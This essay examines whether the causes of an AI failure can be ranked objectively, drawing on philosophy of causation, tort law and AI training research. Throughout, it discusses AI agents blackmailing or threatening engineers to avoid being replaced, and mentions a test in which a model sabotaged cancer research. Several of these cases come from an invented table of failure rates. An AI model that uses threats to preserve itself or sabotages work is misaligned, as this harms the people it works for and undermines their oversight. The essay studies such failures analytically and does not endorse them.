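# Can we say objectively which cause of an AI failure mattered most?

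## What it means to say that one cause of an AI failure mattered more

When an AI model does something harmful, investigators usually want to know which cause mattered most. After tests in which Claude models blackmailed fictional engineers, Anthropic, the company that makes them, concluded in *Teaching Claude why* that the behaviour came largely from the first stage of training and that later training had failed to discourage it. "Largely" is a claim about causal weight, which is how important one cause of an outcome was compared with the others. Other people, looking at other failures, put most of the weight on later training or on the situation in which the model was used.

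A ranking of causes may be true or false, as a statement about a model's failure rate is, or it may only reflect what the speaker cares about or can change. Historians and biologists argued over this first. Northcott (2008) begins *Weighted Explanations in History* with the question of whether Rome fell more because of barbarian invasions or internal decay, and biologists had a similar dispute over nature and nurture.

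### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights (unrelated to causal weight), which training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides AI development into six stages, from collecting data to updating the product after release, and notes that the stages often overlap and that different companies sometimes carry them out. A coarser division into pretraining, fine-tuning and deployment context is enough for an inquiry into causes.

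Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Developers gather a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, filter it, and train the model to predict it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers aren't yet training the model how to behave, but it has to learn more than grammar and facts to predict text. A model trained on thousands of stories in which a threatened computer turns on its operators has learned what tends to come next in such a story, and this may affect how it responds when a user later puts it in a similar position.

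Fine-tuning, which many developers call "post-training", is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of the answers it should give. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training process rewards some and penalises others, often based on human ratings. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that aims to make the model's conduct harmless, and it can leave gaps. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Anthropic's post, reports that nearly all the harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat without tool calls, the commands a model uses to search files or send an email. Good conduct learned in chat may not carry over when the model works as an agent, taking such actions on someone's behalf.

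Deployment context is everything outside the weights when the model acts: its instructions, tools, task and permissions, and the safeguards around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction between a model, such as GPT-5, and a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. The same weights can behave quite differently in different contexts. In one test, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much less often when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used a randomly chosen name.

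An experiment on small models illustrates all three. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four models of 6.9 billion weights each, alike in design but pretrained on different amounts and kinds of writing about AI. Every model was given thousands of short scenarios with two options, one acceptable and one harmful. On the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles, the model pretrained on ordinary web text picked the harmful option 45% of the time. The rate was 31% with most writing about AI filtered out, and 9% with extra machine-written documents about well-behaved AIs mixed in, which made up about 1% of the text. The effect did not depend on pretraining on matching documents, since the rates were 40%, 22% and 6% on 1,503 further scenarios for which the researchers had generated none.

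Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same fine-tuning, which lowered the worst rates but left differences between the models. A standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, given at the time of use, lowered the rates further, to 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the one with the added good examples. The fourth model, which had received extra documents about *misbehaving* AIs, did worse than the ordinary model on the article scenarios before fine-tuning, at 51%, but better afterwards. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, the researchers did not repeat the training runs because of the cost, and choosing between two options is very different from acting. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining text can change how often a model chooses badly, but weak evidence about the size of that effect in a commercial product.

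### Many causes, and what would have happened otherwise

Striking a match produces a flame only if there is enough oxygen in the air. Northcott uses this example to show that the strength of a cause depends on the conditions around it. The example also shows that an effect can require several things to be in place. Suppose an AI agent sends a threatening email to avoid being replaced. The agent tended to continue such situations badly, and its safety training had not changed that tendency. It also had an email account, a goal that conflicted with its operator's plans, and compromising information to use as a threat, and nobody was checking its outgoing mail. If any one of these conditions had been missing, there would probably have been no threat. Many things can therefore qualify as causes of a failure, and people who agree on all of them can still disagree about how to rank them.

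Short accounts of an AI failure tend to leave out some of the causes. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, quotes the company as saying that internet text was the "original source" of the behaviour. An original source comes early in the chain of causes, but it may not have mattered more than the later ones, and the word "responsible" in the headline blurs this distinction.

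People usually test whether something was a cause, and begin to ask how much it mattered, by using a counterfactual, which is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. An example is "If the agent had had no email account, it would not have sent the threat." The philosopher David Lewis built the best-known theory of causation on such statements in 1973. He tied their truth to similarity between possible worlds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains. Roughly, the statement about the email account is true if the agent sends no threat in the worlds most like the actual one where it has no account.

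For AI training the idea has a more workmanlike form. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask of each stage how the model's behaviour would have changed if the updates from that stage had not occurred. Write Y(1) for some measure of the final model's behaviour with the stage, and Y(0) for the same measure without it. The effect of the stage is then

τ = Y(1) − Y(0).

The subtraction is easy, but the developer has trained only one model and can observe only Y(1). To learn Y(0), it must either train a second model or estimate what that model would have done. Even for Tice and colleagues' small models, each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, and a full second run is seldom realistic for a leading commercial model.

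A counterfactual also needs a specific alternative. "Had the developer skipped safety training" and "had the developer included tools in the safety training" describe different models, so the answer to how much the safety training mattered may differ widely between them. The alternative to a cause is called its contrast, and a claim about how much the cause mattered is incomplete without it.

Counterfactuals also miss some causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a terminally ill patient who dies because a clerical error led to an overdose of morphine. Without the overdose the disease would have killed her, so in a sense the error made no difference to whether she died. Almost everyone still judges that the morphine caused her death. The same difficulty arises when an AI agent has two ways of doing the same damage, because it might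 have used the other if the one it used had been blocked.

### One event, or the rate of such events

Some causal claims are about a single case, such as "The drought caused the famine," and others are general, such as "Drowsy driving causes crashes." Philosophers call these "token" and "type" claims, and both examples come from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Philosophers disagree about whether the two kinds of claim describe different relations in the world. Some think they do, while others hold that a general claim only sums up many single cases.

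This difference matters in practice for AI failures. "Stories about scheming machines made this agent send this email" is a claim about a single case, while "such stories raise the rate at which agents send threats" is a general claim. Experiments like that of Tice and colleagues, which measure failure rates over thousands of trials, bear directly on general claims but only loosely on single cases. In their experiment, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose badly 45% of the time, and the one pretrained on filtered text did so 31% of the time. Presumably many of the first model's bad choices would have occurred with the filtered text as well, but we can't tell which ones from the percentages. Someone could therefore know the general effect of the text exactly and still be unable to say whether it made the difference in a given case.

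It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and generalize from one incident. An investigator may establish that one agent would have done no harm without a particular permission, but withdrawing that permission from every agent would lower the failure rate much only if other agents often fail in the same way.

### What "objective" can mean

Much of the disagreement over ranking causes comes from people using "objective" for different things.

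In the most basic sense used here, a ranking of causes is objective if, once someone has fixed the question, its truth doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Fixing the question means choosing the outcome, the list of causes, the contrast for each cause and the surrounding conditions, and people make these choices according to what they want to know. Northcott argues that after these choices, the strength of a cause is as objective as a compass bearing, which is a matter of fact even though it depends on the point it is measured from.

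Investigators also have to agree on what each named cause includes. Some researchers treat roughly the last tenth of the training before fine-tuning as a separate stage called "midtraining", while Tice and colleagues generally count it as pretraining. Two investigators who draw that boundary differently can assign different weights to "pretraining" even if they agree on all the facts.

Northcott also distinguishes counterfactuals that are hard to evaluate from those that have no answer. Even if nobody will pay to retrain a large model without certain stories, there may still be a fact about how it would have behaved. But confident claims about that fact need some other support.

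"Objective" can also mean that competent investigators agree. Agreement is a useful sign of truth, and it matters most when someone has to act on a ranking they cannot check. A court or regulator that cannot run the experiments itself often has no other sign to rely on. But investigators may agree because they all relied on the same flawed test, or disagree about a question that has an answer because none of them has the resources to find it.

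Finally, people call a claim objective when it is free of value judgements. Rankings of AI failures rarely start out that way, because calling a model's action a failure implies that the model should have done something else. The later steps need not involve value judgements. People may argue on moral grounds about which emails count as blackmail, but once they agree on a definition, they can count the emails without further moral judgement. Moving from "this cause made the larger difference" to "these people are to blame" requires value judgements again.

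From here on, a claim is "objective", without qualification, if its truth doesn't depend on anyone's interests once someone has fixed the question. This is the sense worth asking about, because if rankings of causes weren't objective in this way, people who agreed on a ranking would not be agreeing on any fact about which cause mattered more.

### An invented table of failure rates

It helps to have a case in which all the facts are known. The figures below are invented, and they describe no real model. Suppose that a developer could build the same model in every combination of three factors and test each version so many times that chance no longer affected the results. A failure is any reply or action in which the model threatens someone to get its way. The factors are:

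- **Data:** pretraining text rich in stories of scheming AIs. The contrast is the same text with those stories removed.
- **Tuning:** safety training on chat only. The contrast is safety training that also includes tools.
- **Context:** the model works as an agent that is about to be replaced. The contrast is an ordinary chat.

| Factors present (invented example) | Pretraining text | Safety training | Situation | Failure rate |
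|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | stories removed | chat and tools | ordinary chat | 0% |
| Data only | rich in stories | chat and tools | ordinary chat | 6% |
| Tuning only | stories removed | chat only | ordinary chat | 3% |
| Context only | stories removed | chat and tools | agent facing replacement | 0% |
| Data and tuning | rich in stories | chat only | ordinary chat | 12% |
| Data and context | rich in stories | chat and tools | agent facing replacement | 24% |
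| Tuning and context | stories removed | chat only | agent facing replacement | 30% |
| All three | rich in stories | chat only | agent facing replacement | 60% |

Each row describes a complete set-up, and a factor marked "absent" is replaced by its contrast. For example, the agent in the row for context only faces replacement, but its pretraining text had no stories of scheming AIs and its safety training covered tools, and it never fails. The "tuning" factor is a gap in the safety training, so "present" means that the training left tools out.

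The rows also supply the counterfactuals that real investigators have to estimate. Take the last one, where all three factors are present and the model fails in 60% of trials. How much of that depends on the context? Keep the pretraining text and the safety training as they are, and change only the situation, from an agent facing replacement to an ordinary chat. That leads to the row for data and tuning, where the rate is 12%. The difference is

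60 − 12 = 48 percentage points.

The removal effect of context is how far the failure rate falls when context is switched to its contrast and the other factors stay as they were. In a thousand trials, failures would fall from 600 to 120, a drop of 48 percentage points. Anyone who does the subtraction gets the same result, whatever they hope to find, but it applies only to this contrast and these conditions. The table has no row for an agent with the same tools and no prospect of replacement, so the 48-point figure can't be used for that case.

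## Naming the main cause, assigning blame and choosing a fix

The 48-point removal effect in the invented table measures only how much difference one factor made. Someone who asks for "the main cause" of a failure may want to know that, but may equally want to know what was unusual about the case, who is to blame or what to do about it. These questions can have different answers, and much of the case against objective rankings depends on confusing them.

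### Four questions in one phrase

Suppose that all three factors are present, as in the last row of the table, and the model threatens an engineer to avoid being replaced. In this invented example, the developer's safety team knew that customers would run the model as an agent, but left tools out of the safety training to save time. Nobody knew how many stories about scheming AIs were in the pretraining text until an audit after the incident. The agent could send email without anyone's approval.

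A journalist wants a cause worth mentioning. Her readers already know that the agent was about to be replaced, because every account of the incident starts there, so she writes about the stories in the pretraining text. An engineer wants to know which factor most affected the failure rate. Removing the pretraining text lowers the rate by 30 points, removing the safety training lowers it by 36, and removing the situation lowers it by 48, so she names the situation.

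A lawyer who wants to know who is at fault points to the safety team, which knew about the gap and left it open. The customer did nothing wrong by replacing an old agent, even though the situation made the largest difference. The customer wants to know what to change. It can't retrain the model and doesn't want to keep old agents forever, so it has a person approve every outgoing email, a safeguard that isn't listed in the table.

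All four can be right. They seem to disagree only if each writes "the main cause was" and the others read the phrase in their own sense. The best fix can also change while the causes stay the same. If someone invents a cheap way to filter pretraining text next year, filtering may become the better fix, but that won't change what led to this year's threat.

### Picking one cause out of many

The journalist's choice is an example of causal selection, which means picking one of many causes to call "the cause". The classic argument that such choices reflect interests comes from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that every condition of a result is equally indispensable to it. Strassfeld (1992), in *Causal Comparisons*, quotes Mill and finds the same idea in Edward Lucas White's book on the fall of Rome. White wrote that if it took both malarial mosquitoes and the spread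 of Christianity to undo the empire, then the mosquitoes were as necessary as the Christians.

Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, call a concept of causation "egalitarian" if it treats all the conditions an effect depended on as equally its causes. On such a concept, the causes of an email being sent include its author pressing "send", the laptop having power, the room having oxygen and no hungry lion coming in. David Lewis built his counterfactual theory to capture a concept of this kind. He knew that people single out causes that are abnormal, under human control, good or bad, or just the ones they want to talk about. He called these ways of selecting causes "principles of invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about them.

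The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré give an example, retold by Strassfeld, of a man with a stomach ulcer who eats parsnips and gets indigestion. His wife blames the parsnips because she wants to know why he is ill today when he usually gets by. His doctor blames the ulcer, wanting to know why he is ill when other men eat parsnips without trouble. Each picks out whatever departs from what they have in mind as normal, and neither has the facts wrong.

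Investigators of an AI agent's failure can also name different main causes depending on which cases they compare. If a laboratory puts fifty models through the same scenario, in which each faces replacement, and one sends threats, the laboratory will look for what was odd about that model, because the scenario was the same for all fifty. A company that runs one model in fifty jobs will look instead for what was odd about the job in which it failed.

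Which cause people name also depends on what they can control. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, whose view Bebb and Beebee discuss, thinks people pick out causes largely to find changes that will work, given what else they can expect, manage and want. That would explain why a customer who can't alter the training tends to talk about permissions, while a developer tends to talk about training if it can't supervise every customer.

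### What the experiments found

Experimental philosophers have tested how people with no theory to defend select causes. In the best-known test, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but both groups take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. If either had left a pen, she would have had one.

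Joshua Knobe and B. Fraser gave this story to 18 undergraduates in 2008. On average, the students agreed that Professor Smith had caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant had. The sample was tiny, but Bebb and Beebee cite more than a dozen later papers in support and consider the effect one of the most robust in experimental philosophy. The norm need not be moral, since people also tend to select a statistically unusual cause over a usual one. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) found a similar pattern when nobody was to blame. Two factors combined to produce an outcome, and people gave the higher causal rating to the one that was not "supposed" to happen.

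Hitchcock and Knobe explain the pattern by saying that some counterfactuals come to mind more easily than others. People readily imagine the professor obeying the rule, and see that the receptionist would then have had a pen. They seldom imagine the assistant leaving a pen that she was free to take, although that would have helped just as much. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is sensible because abnormal events are usually the best place to intervene. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer accept the same explanation but call the habit a bias, like the ones that distort people's estimates of probability. Mark Alicke and colleagues instead propose that people who want to blame someone exaggerate how much control that person had, and therefore how much that person caused.

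The ratings may not measure beliefs about causes at all. The sentence "the assistant caused the problem" suggests that the assistant did something wrong, just as telling a driver who needs petrol about a station down the road suggests that it is open. People may reject the sentence for that reason while believing that both acts were causes.

The evidence is mixed on whether people count someone who broke no rule as a cause. In a 2015 study, Randolph Clarke and colleagues described a collision involving a driver called Greta, who had broken no rule, and asked people whether she was "one of the causes". They reminded some participants that the collision had many causes, and even that it wouldn't have happened if Greta had stayed out of the intersection. The reminders had no effect, and only 38% agreed even slightly that she was a cause. But in an unpublished study by Wesley Buckwalter, a computer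 deleted some emails because two people had logged on, one of them against the rules. When participants could answer "both", over 90% did.

An experiment by Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann (2015) is more relevant to AI failures. A gardener has two insecticides. He has read that the combination can kill plants, so he forbids his assistants to use one of them. One assistant uses it anyway, the other uses the permitted one, and the plants that got both dry up. People who read this as a story rated the disobedient assistant as more of a cause than the obedient one. Other participants instead saw slides of plants that had received neither chemical, one or both, and their ratings of the two assistants did not differ significantly.

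Readers of a table of failure rates are in much the same position as the people who saw the slides. An incident report, by contrast, is usually a story, often with a broken rule in it. If the result carries over to incident reports, a panel that ranks causes after reading one will tend to favour whichever cause involved breaking a policy, and its members may agree for that reason alone.

### Whether causation itself depends on norms

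Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from this research: whether something is a cause at all depends partly on whether it violated a norm. If they are right, office rules help determine what caused the pen shortage. If the rule were reversed, so that professors could take pens and assistants could not, the assistant would be the cause, even if everyone did exactly the same things. Norms can also conflict. Professors in the story take pens all the time, so Professor Smith's act was statistically normal even though it broke the rules.

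McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, argues that philosophers have moved much too fast from how people judge causes to what causation is. McDonald's alternative, causal relativism, holds that one thing causes another relative to a background set of possibilities. Suppose the professor might have left his pen while the assistant takes one regardless. Against that background, the professor's act makes the difference. If instead the assistant might have left the pen while the professor takes one regardless, the assistant's act makes the difference. On this view, both relations hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and norms only explain why people pay attention to the professor.

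A second argument for building norms into causation concerns why people ask what caused a particular event. They can explain and predict most things from general causal knowledge and the details of the situation, so it is hard to see what they gain by asking. Hitchcock answers that the question helps them choose what to do within the rules that limit their choices. McDonald replies that a concept may come from how people learn rather than from what it is good for. When one shape on a screen touches another and the second moves off at once, viewers see the first as launching it. A long enough delay or a gap between the shapes destroys the impression. Viewers don't need to know what is normal to see a launch, and infants seem to rely on cues of this kind very early. McDonald presents this account of how the concept develops as a proposal. It is more speculative than the reply about background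 possibilities, which doesn't depend on it.

Bebb and Beebee are more cautious. They think the experiments leave open whether the ordinary concept is egalitarian, and they doubt that more experiments on the underlying psychology will settle the matter, since Hitchcock and Knobe agree with Blanchard and Schaffer about the psychology and still disagree about whether it misleads people. The answer matters less for ranking the causes of AI failures than one might expect, because Hitchcock and Knobe, who want norms in the ordinary concept, accept that equal treatment is right for what they call causal structure, the pattern of which factors depend on which. The invented table describes such a pattern, and readers don't need to know what counts as normal to understand it.

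### Root causes

Accident investigators often look for a "root cause", by which they usually mean something early in the chain of events. But the chain has no natural beginning. The model learned from stories about scheming machines, people wrote those stories because others enjoyed them, and so on. Investigators have to stop somewhere, and they often stop at something the organisation can change or someone it can hold responsible. These are reasonable places to stop, but the choice depends on what the investigation is for.

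Legal scholars have also disagreed about whether an earlier cause matters more. Strassfeld examines Aaron Gershonowitz's proposal that if one cause of a harm led to another cause, the earlier one is more important. Gershonowitz's example is a Texas lawsuit over a pick-up truck with a defective carburettor. The truck accelerated unexpectedly, so its owner replaced the carburettor, then reinstalled the original very badly. The truck later ran out of control on a curve. Gershonowitz thinks the defect mattered more than the bad reinstallation, because without the defect the owner would never have touched the carburettor.

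Strassfeld answers that the owner's carelessness was also needed for the botched repair. He adds that the treaty that ended the First World War helped Hitler gain power, but few historians consider it a more important cause of the Second World War than Hitler.

Nineteenth-century American courts often gave most weight to the last wrongdoer. In an 1898 case, a railway had let a platform become soaked with oil, and a man lit his pipe and dropped the match on it. The court treated the railway's negligence as only a remote cause of the fire. Strassfeld finds no purely causal reason to prefer either the earliest cause or the latest.

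An account of an AI failure can favour the earliest cause, by tracing a threat back to internet text, or the latest, by ending with an unguarded email account. In the invented table, the earliest factor, the pretraining text, has the smallest removal effect, but with other numbers it could have had the largest without changing its place in the sequence.

### Courts that compare causes and courts that compare faults

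Judges have had to work with such comparisons to divide up money. American law once denied any compensation to injured people who had been careless themselves. By the mid-1980s, 44 states had moved to some form of comparative negligence, under which a court reduces the award according to the injured person's share of the fault.

Comparing negligence works when both sides were careless. But a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable care, and then there is no negligence to compare with the user's. In a 1978 case, the Supreme Court of California acknowledged the complaint that weighing the user's negligence against this kind of liability meant comparing apples and oranges. Some legal scholars proposed comparing causes instead, and Strassfeld counted at least sixteen states that did so in some or all cases, or that compared a mixture of causes and faults.

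Few of these courts explained what comparing causes meant. Texas forms asked jurors to give each party a percentage of causation, and typical instructions said nothing about how to arrive at one. Strassfeld found five things that "a more important cause" might mean:

- It produces harms of this type more often than the other cause does.
- It brought about the other cause.
- The harm needed it, whereas something else would have stood in for the other cause.
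- Without it, the outcome would have been less like what actually happened than it would have been without the other cause.
- The person behind it deserves more of the responsibility.

The fourth meaning comes from the philosopher Raymond Martin and is closest to what the engineer wanted to know. Strassfeld adapts one of Martin's examples. A proposal needed 21 votes to pass a faculty meeting and got exactly 21. One professor controlled five of them and another controlled only her own. Both were necessary, since the proposal would have failed without either professor's votes. But it would have had 16 votes without the first professor and 20 without the second, so the first mattered more.

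The same test reverses the court's ranking in the railway fire. Strassfeld reasons that many other things could have set an oily platform alight, whereas a match dropped on a clean one would most likely have burned out. An investigator could apply the test to an AI agent by checking whether some other pressure would have led it to make a threat if the replacement had never come up.

The fifth meaning is openly moral and depends on whether people knew of the risk, how valuable their conduct was and how far the harm was from the act. Strassfeld recommends combining it with Martin's test only when the faults can't be compared directly, and he expects no more than rough justice from the result. The combined test may be good enough for a court, which has to divide damages, but it is a poor way to report what caused an AI failure. A reader who sees that shortened safety training was "60% responsible"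 can't tell how much of that figure reflects the difference it made and how much reflects disapproval of the people who shortened it.

### From selection to weight

All this may suggest that causal weights are as subjective as the choice of a headline. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An AI failure has many causes, and it would not have happened without each of them.
2. Nothing in the events marks out one of these as "the" cause.
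3. So people choose "the" cause according to their interests, such as what is unusual, blameworthy or open to change.
4. So how much each cause mattered also depends on people's interests.

The first step is true of most failures, though not of an agent that had a second way to do the same damage. The second is Mill's point, and Lewis accepted it. The experiments support the third, although the slides and the option of answering "both" show that people sometimes treat causes equally. The fourth doesn't follow, because choosing which cause to name is a different task from finding out how much difference each one made. Strassfeld separates the two tasks by assuming that the law has already picked out the causes and considering only how to weigh them. In the invented case, the journalist, the engineer, the lawyer and the customer name four different things, but they can all accept the same three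 removal effects.

The argument reaches its fourth step only with the further premise that a cause's weight consists in whatever leads people to select it. Joseph Halpern and Hitchcock (2015) have a theory of this sort, in which causation comes in degrees that depend on norms. We see that the professor's act mattered by imagining a morning on which he leaves the pen and the assistant takes one, as the rules allow. Seeing that the assistant's act mattered requires imagining a less normal morning, on which the professor takes a pen and the assistant doesn't. The theory therefore counts the professor as more of a cause.

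People may use "more of a cause" in this way, but Bebb and Beebee describe the theory as an exception, since other philosophers who believe in degrees of causation generally base them on objective factors. The removal effects would still be facts about the model even if everyone reserved the word "weight" for something else.

One cause can matter more than another even when both were necessary. In the faculty vote, both professors' votes were necessary, yet one made a larger difference. This is a good answer to the argument that ranking causes is meaningless, rather than subjective, because every cause was necessary and necessity has no degrees. The argument is even easier to answer with failure rates, because none of the three factors in the table's last row is strictly necessary for failure. The model still fails 30%, 24% or 12% of the time, depending on which one is missing.

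Even so, an investigator's interests can still affect how causes are weighed. Martin's test requires judging which imagined outcome is more like the real one, and Strassfeld admits that such judgements depend on one's purpose. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which one glass holds water, another hydrochloric acid and a third water with red dye in it. The first two look alike, but a thirsty person has good reason to group the first with the third. Similarly, if the agent would have leaked a confidential file instead of sending a threat without the stories, whether that counts as nearly the same failure or a quite different one depends on what the investigator cares about. Counting threats under an agreed definition avoids this problem only as long as nobody wants to count anything else.

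## Importance measured against a stated alternative

Historians have rarely explained what they mean when they rank causes. The historian J. H. Hexter complained that they kept their assumptions about this "tactfully concealed from the public in the interest of avoiding intellectual scandal". Northcott found the remark in the work of the philosopher Raymond Martin, whose test Strassfeld applied to the faculty vote.

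*Causes, Conditions, and Causal Importance* (Martin 1982) begins with the different complaints people could be making when they call judgements of causal importance "subjective". If a historian ranks barbarian invasions above internal decay as a cause of Rome's fall, one critic may suspect bias, another may think the evidence too thin, and a third may think that the historian and his opponents mean different things by "mattered more". All three can accept that the ranking is true or false. Only a critic who thinks that no amount of evidence or clarity would settle the question denies this.

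Martin believed that historians can judge importance objectively. Northcott restates the account from Martin (1989), in *The Past Within Us*, as follows. Relative to a comparison situation, which is a specific way things might have gone instead, A was a more important cause of an outcome than B if:

1. A was necessary for the outcome, or B was not; and
2. without B, something closer to the actual outcome would have happened than without A.

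The second condition is the one that settled the faculty vote.

Both conditions depend on claims about what would have happened. Pork (1985), in *Assessing Relative Causal Importance in History*, agreed with Martin that objective judgements were possible and asked how historians could justify these claims. Historians usually look, more or less by intuition, for a real situation that resembles the imagined one. Pork worried about how they could know that the two are alike in the respects that matter. An investigator who compares two companies' AI models faces the same problem because the models differ in far more than the cause under study. But unlike a historian, the investigator can also copy one model's weights exactly and run the copy in a different situation.

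### The difference a cause made

Northcott builds the alternative and the surroundings into the definition of importance. The strength of a cause C for an effect E is

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W).

C₁ is the actual level of the cause and C₀ is its contrast. W is the background conditions, meaning everything else that affects the outcome. Each term is the amount of the effect in those circumstances, or its probability if the effect either happens or doesn't. This is the subtraction Y(1) − Y(0) from the first section, with the alternative and the background conditions stated explicitly.

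To find how much a kick accelerated a ball, we subtract the acceleration the ball would have had without the kick from the acceleration it had with the kick. Everything else must be the same in both cases, because a gust of wind in only one case would mix its effect with that of the kick. Real data often mix causes in this way. In London's cholera epidemic of 1849, people who lived higher up caught the disease much less often, but altitude itself made little difference. Higher places had cleaner water, so a fair test of altitude would have compared high and low places with equally dirty water.

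A cause is strong or weak only relative to a particular effect, and its size is a poor guide to its strength. Northcott uses the example of Waterloo, assuming that neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone. Removing either army would have prevented his defeat, so the two were equally strong causes of it, even if there were ten British soldiers for every Prussian. The British mattered more to the number of French soldiers killed. Small amounts of pretraining text can matter a great deal for the same reason, as the extra documents about well-behaved AIs did in the experiment by Tice and colleagues.

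The background must also be fixed at a particular time. Northcott takes W to be the conditions when the cause occurred, which include the results of earlier causes but not of later ones. Removal effects hold the other factors as they turned out, including the later ones. The two measures agree if the later stages were already settled when the cause occurred, but otherwise they can differ. In a variant of the invented example, the model is certain at the end of pretraining to become an agent facing replacement, but the developer will toss a coin to decide whether safety training includes tools. With the stories, the chance of a threat is 60% if the training is chat-only and 24% if it includes tools, which averages to 42%. Without them, the chances are 30% and 0%, which average to 15%. The stories therefore have a strength of 27 points at the end of pretraining. If the coin toss then leads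 to chat-only training, their removal effect is 30 points.

Dates also matter to Northcott's disagreement with Martin. Martin's first condition implies that an unnecessary cause can never be more important than a necessary one, and Northcott thinks this is wrong. If a necessary cause raises the probability of a disaster from 0 to 10%, and an unnecessary one raises it from 10% to 90%, the unnecessary one seems to have mattered more.

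If the necessary cause came first, its strength measured when it occurred is 10 points and the other cause's is 80, as Northcott's argument requires. But with both causes in place, removing the necessary one lowers the probability from 90% to zero, while removing the other lowers it only to 10%. The necessary cause has the larger removal effect, 90 points against 80. No other cause can have a larger one, because no removal can take a probability below zero. Northcott's objection therefore holds for strengths measured when each cause occurred, but not for a ranking by removal effects.

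### Two rankings from one table

The ranking of the three factors in the invented table compares the situation with an ordinary chat. But a company that relies on agents may not want to go back to chat. It may want to know what would happen if the agent did the same work with the same tools and nobody planned to replace it. Suppose the developer also tests this set-up, leaving the other two factors unchanged, and the model makes threats in 45% of trials (also an invented figure).

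| Factor changed (invented example) | Contrast | Failure rate with the contrast | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | ordinary chat | 12% | 48 points |
| Safety training | chat and tools | 24% | 36 points |
| Pretraining text | stories removed | 30% | 30 points |
| Situation | same agent task, no replacement | 45% | 15 points |

With the new contrast, the situation falls from first place to last. Both rankings are true of the same model, because they compare the situation with different alternatives. Moving from an ordinary chat to agent work without the threat of replacement raises the failure rate by 33 points, from 12% to 45%, and the threat adds another 15, for a total of 48. Attributing all 48 points to the threat would wrongly include the effect of the tools and the task.

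In real data, too, the size of an effect depends on the comparison. On the article scenarios that Tice and colleagues used, before any fine-tuning, ordinary web text raised the rate of bad choices by 14 points compared with the filtered text, and by 36 points compared with the text that included extra good examples. Compared with text that included extra documents about misbehaving AIs, it lowered the rate by 6 points. The question of how much the pretraining text mattered therefore has at least three correct answers.

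### Why relative strengths can be objective

Northcott's argument that such answers are as objective as a compass bearing has four steps:

1. The strength of a cause depends on which cause, effect, contrast and background someone asks about.
2. People choose the cause, the effect and the contrast partly according to their interests.
3. After these choices, the actual level of the effect is a fact, and so is the level it would have had under the contrast.
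4. The strength is the difference between these two levels, so it is a fact as well.

The third step is the vulnerable one because it assumes there are facts about what would have happened. Northcott acknowledges that all talk of causal strength presupposes such facts, and replies only that complete scepticism about them is implausible. That scepticism is harder to defend when the alternative is another version of a model, since a developer with enough money can build that version and count its failures.

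Asking for a contrast makes explicit a comparison that is already part of the question. Anyone who wonders how much difference a substitute made to a football match already has in mind the player who went off. Someone might still suspect a trick, because almost any dispute becomes factual once people have fixed enough of it. Which of two films is better is a factual question if "better" means "longer", but that definition changes the subject in a way that asking for a contrast doesn't.

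Some philosophers still deny that the causes of a single event come in degrees, largely because there are several ways to measure the degrees. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026) reply that degrees can exist and be useful without a unique measure.

### A contrast for the outcome

When asked why he robbed a bank, Willie Sutton supposedly said, "because that's where the money is." That would explain why he robbed a bank rather than a shop, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything. Northcott uses the joke to show that an explanation needs a contrast for the effect as well as for the cause. A full explanation has the form "C₁ rather than C₀ explains why E₁ happened rather than E₀."

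The formula for strength has no term for E₀, the contrasting outcome, so Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, proposes a separate score for how well a cause explains an outcome. The score adds the probability of the actual outcome given the actual cause to the probability of the contrasting outcome given the contrasting cause. A perfect explanation scores 2, and an irrelevant one often scores 1.

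Northcott applies the score to the bombing of Hiroshima, with rough figures for illustration. The weather that day was fine, and Japan was unwilling to surrender. One question is why the bomb fell on 6 August 1945 rather than in the next few days. In bad weather the attack would very probably have come a few days later, so the weather scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If Japan had been willing to surrender, an attack in those few days would have been unlikely, so Japan's attitude scores only 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. But Japan's attitude better explains why the first atomic bombing came in 1945 rather than in some later year.

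Stating a contrast for the outcome also helps with the agent that would have leaked a confidential file if it had not sent a threat. Suppose that in the invented example, the agent without the stories makes a threat in 30% of trials, leaks a file in 50% and does no harm in 20%. In an ordinary chat it has no files to leak, so it makes a threat in 12% of trials and does no harm in the other 88%. The first half of the score is 0.6 for both causes, so only the second half can distinguish them.

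- **Why a threat rather than a leak?** The stories explain this better. Without them the agent would have leaked a file half the time, whereas in an ordinary chat it never would.
- **Why a threat rather than no harm?** The situation explains this better. In an ordinary chat the model would have done no harm 88% of the time, against 20% without the stories.

Two investigators could agree on every figure here and still explain the same email differently because they compared it with different alternatives.

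### Objections to the account

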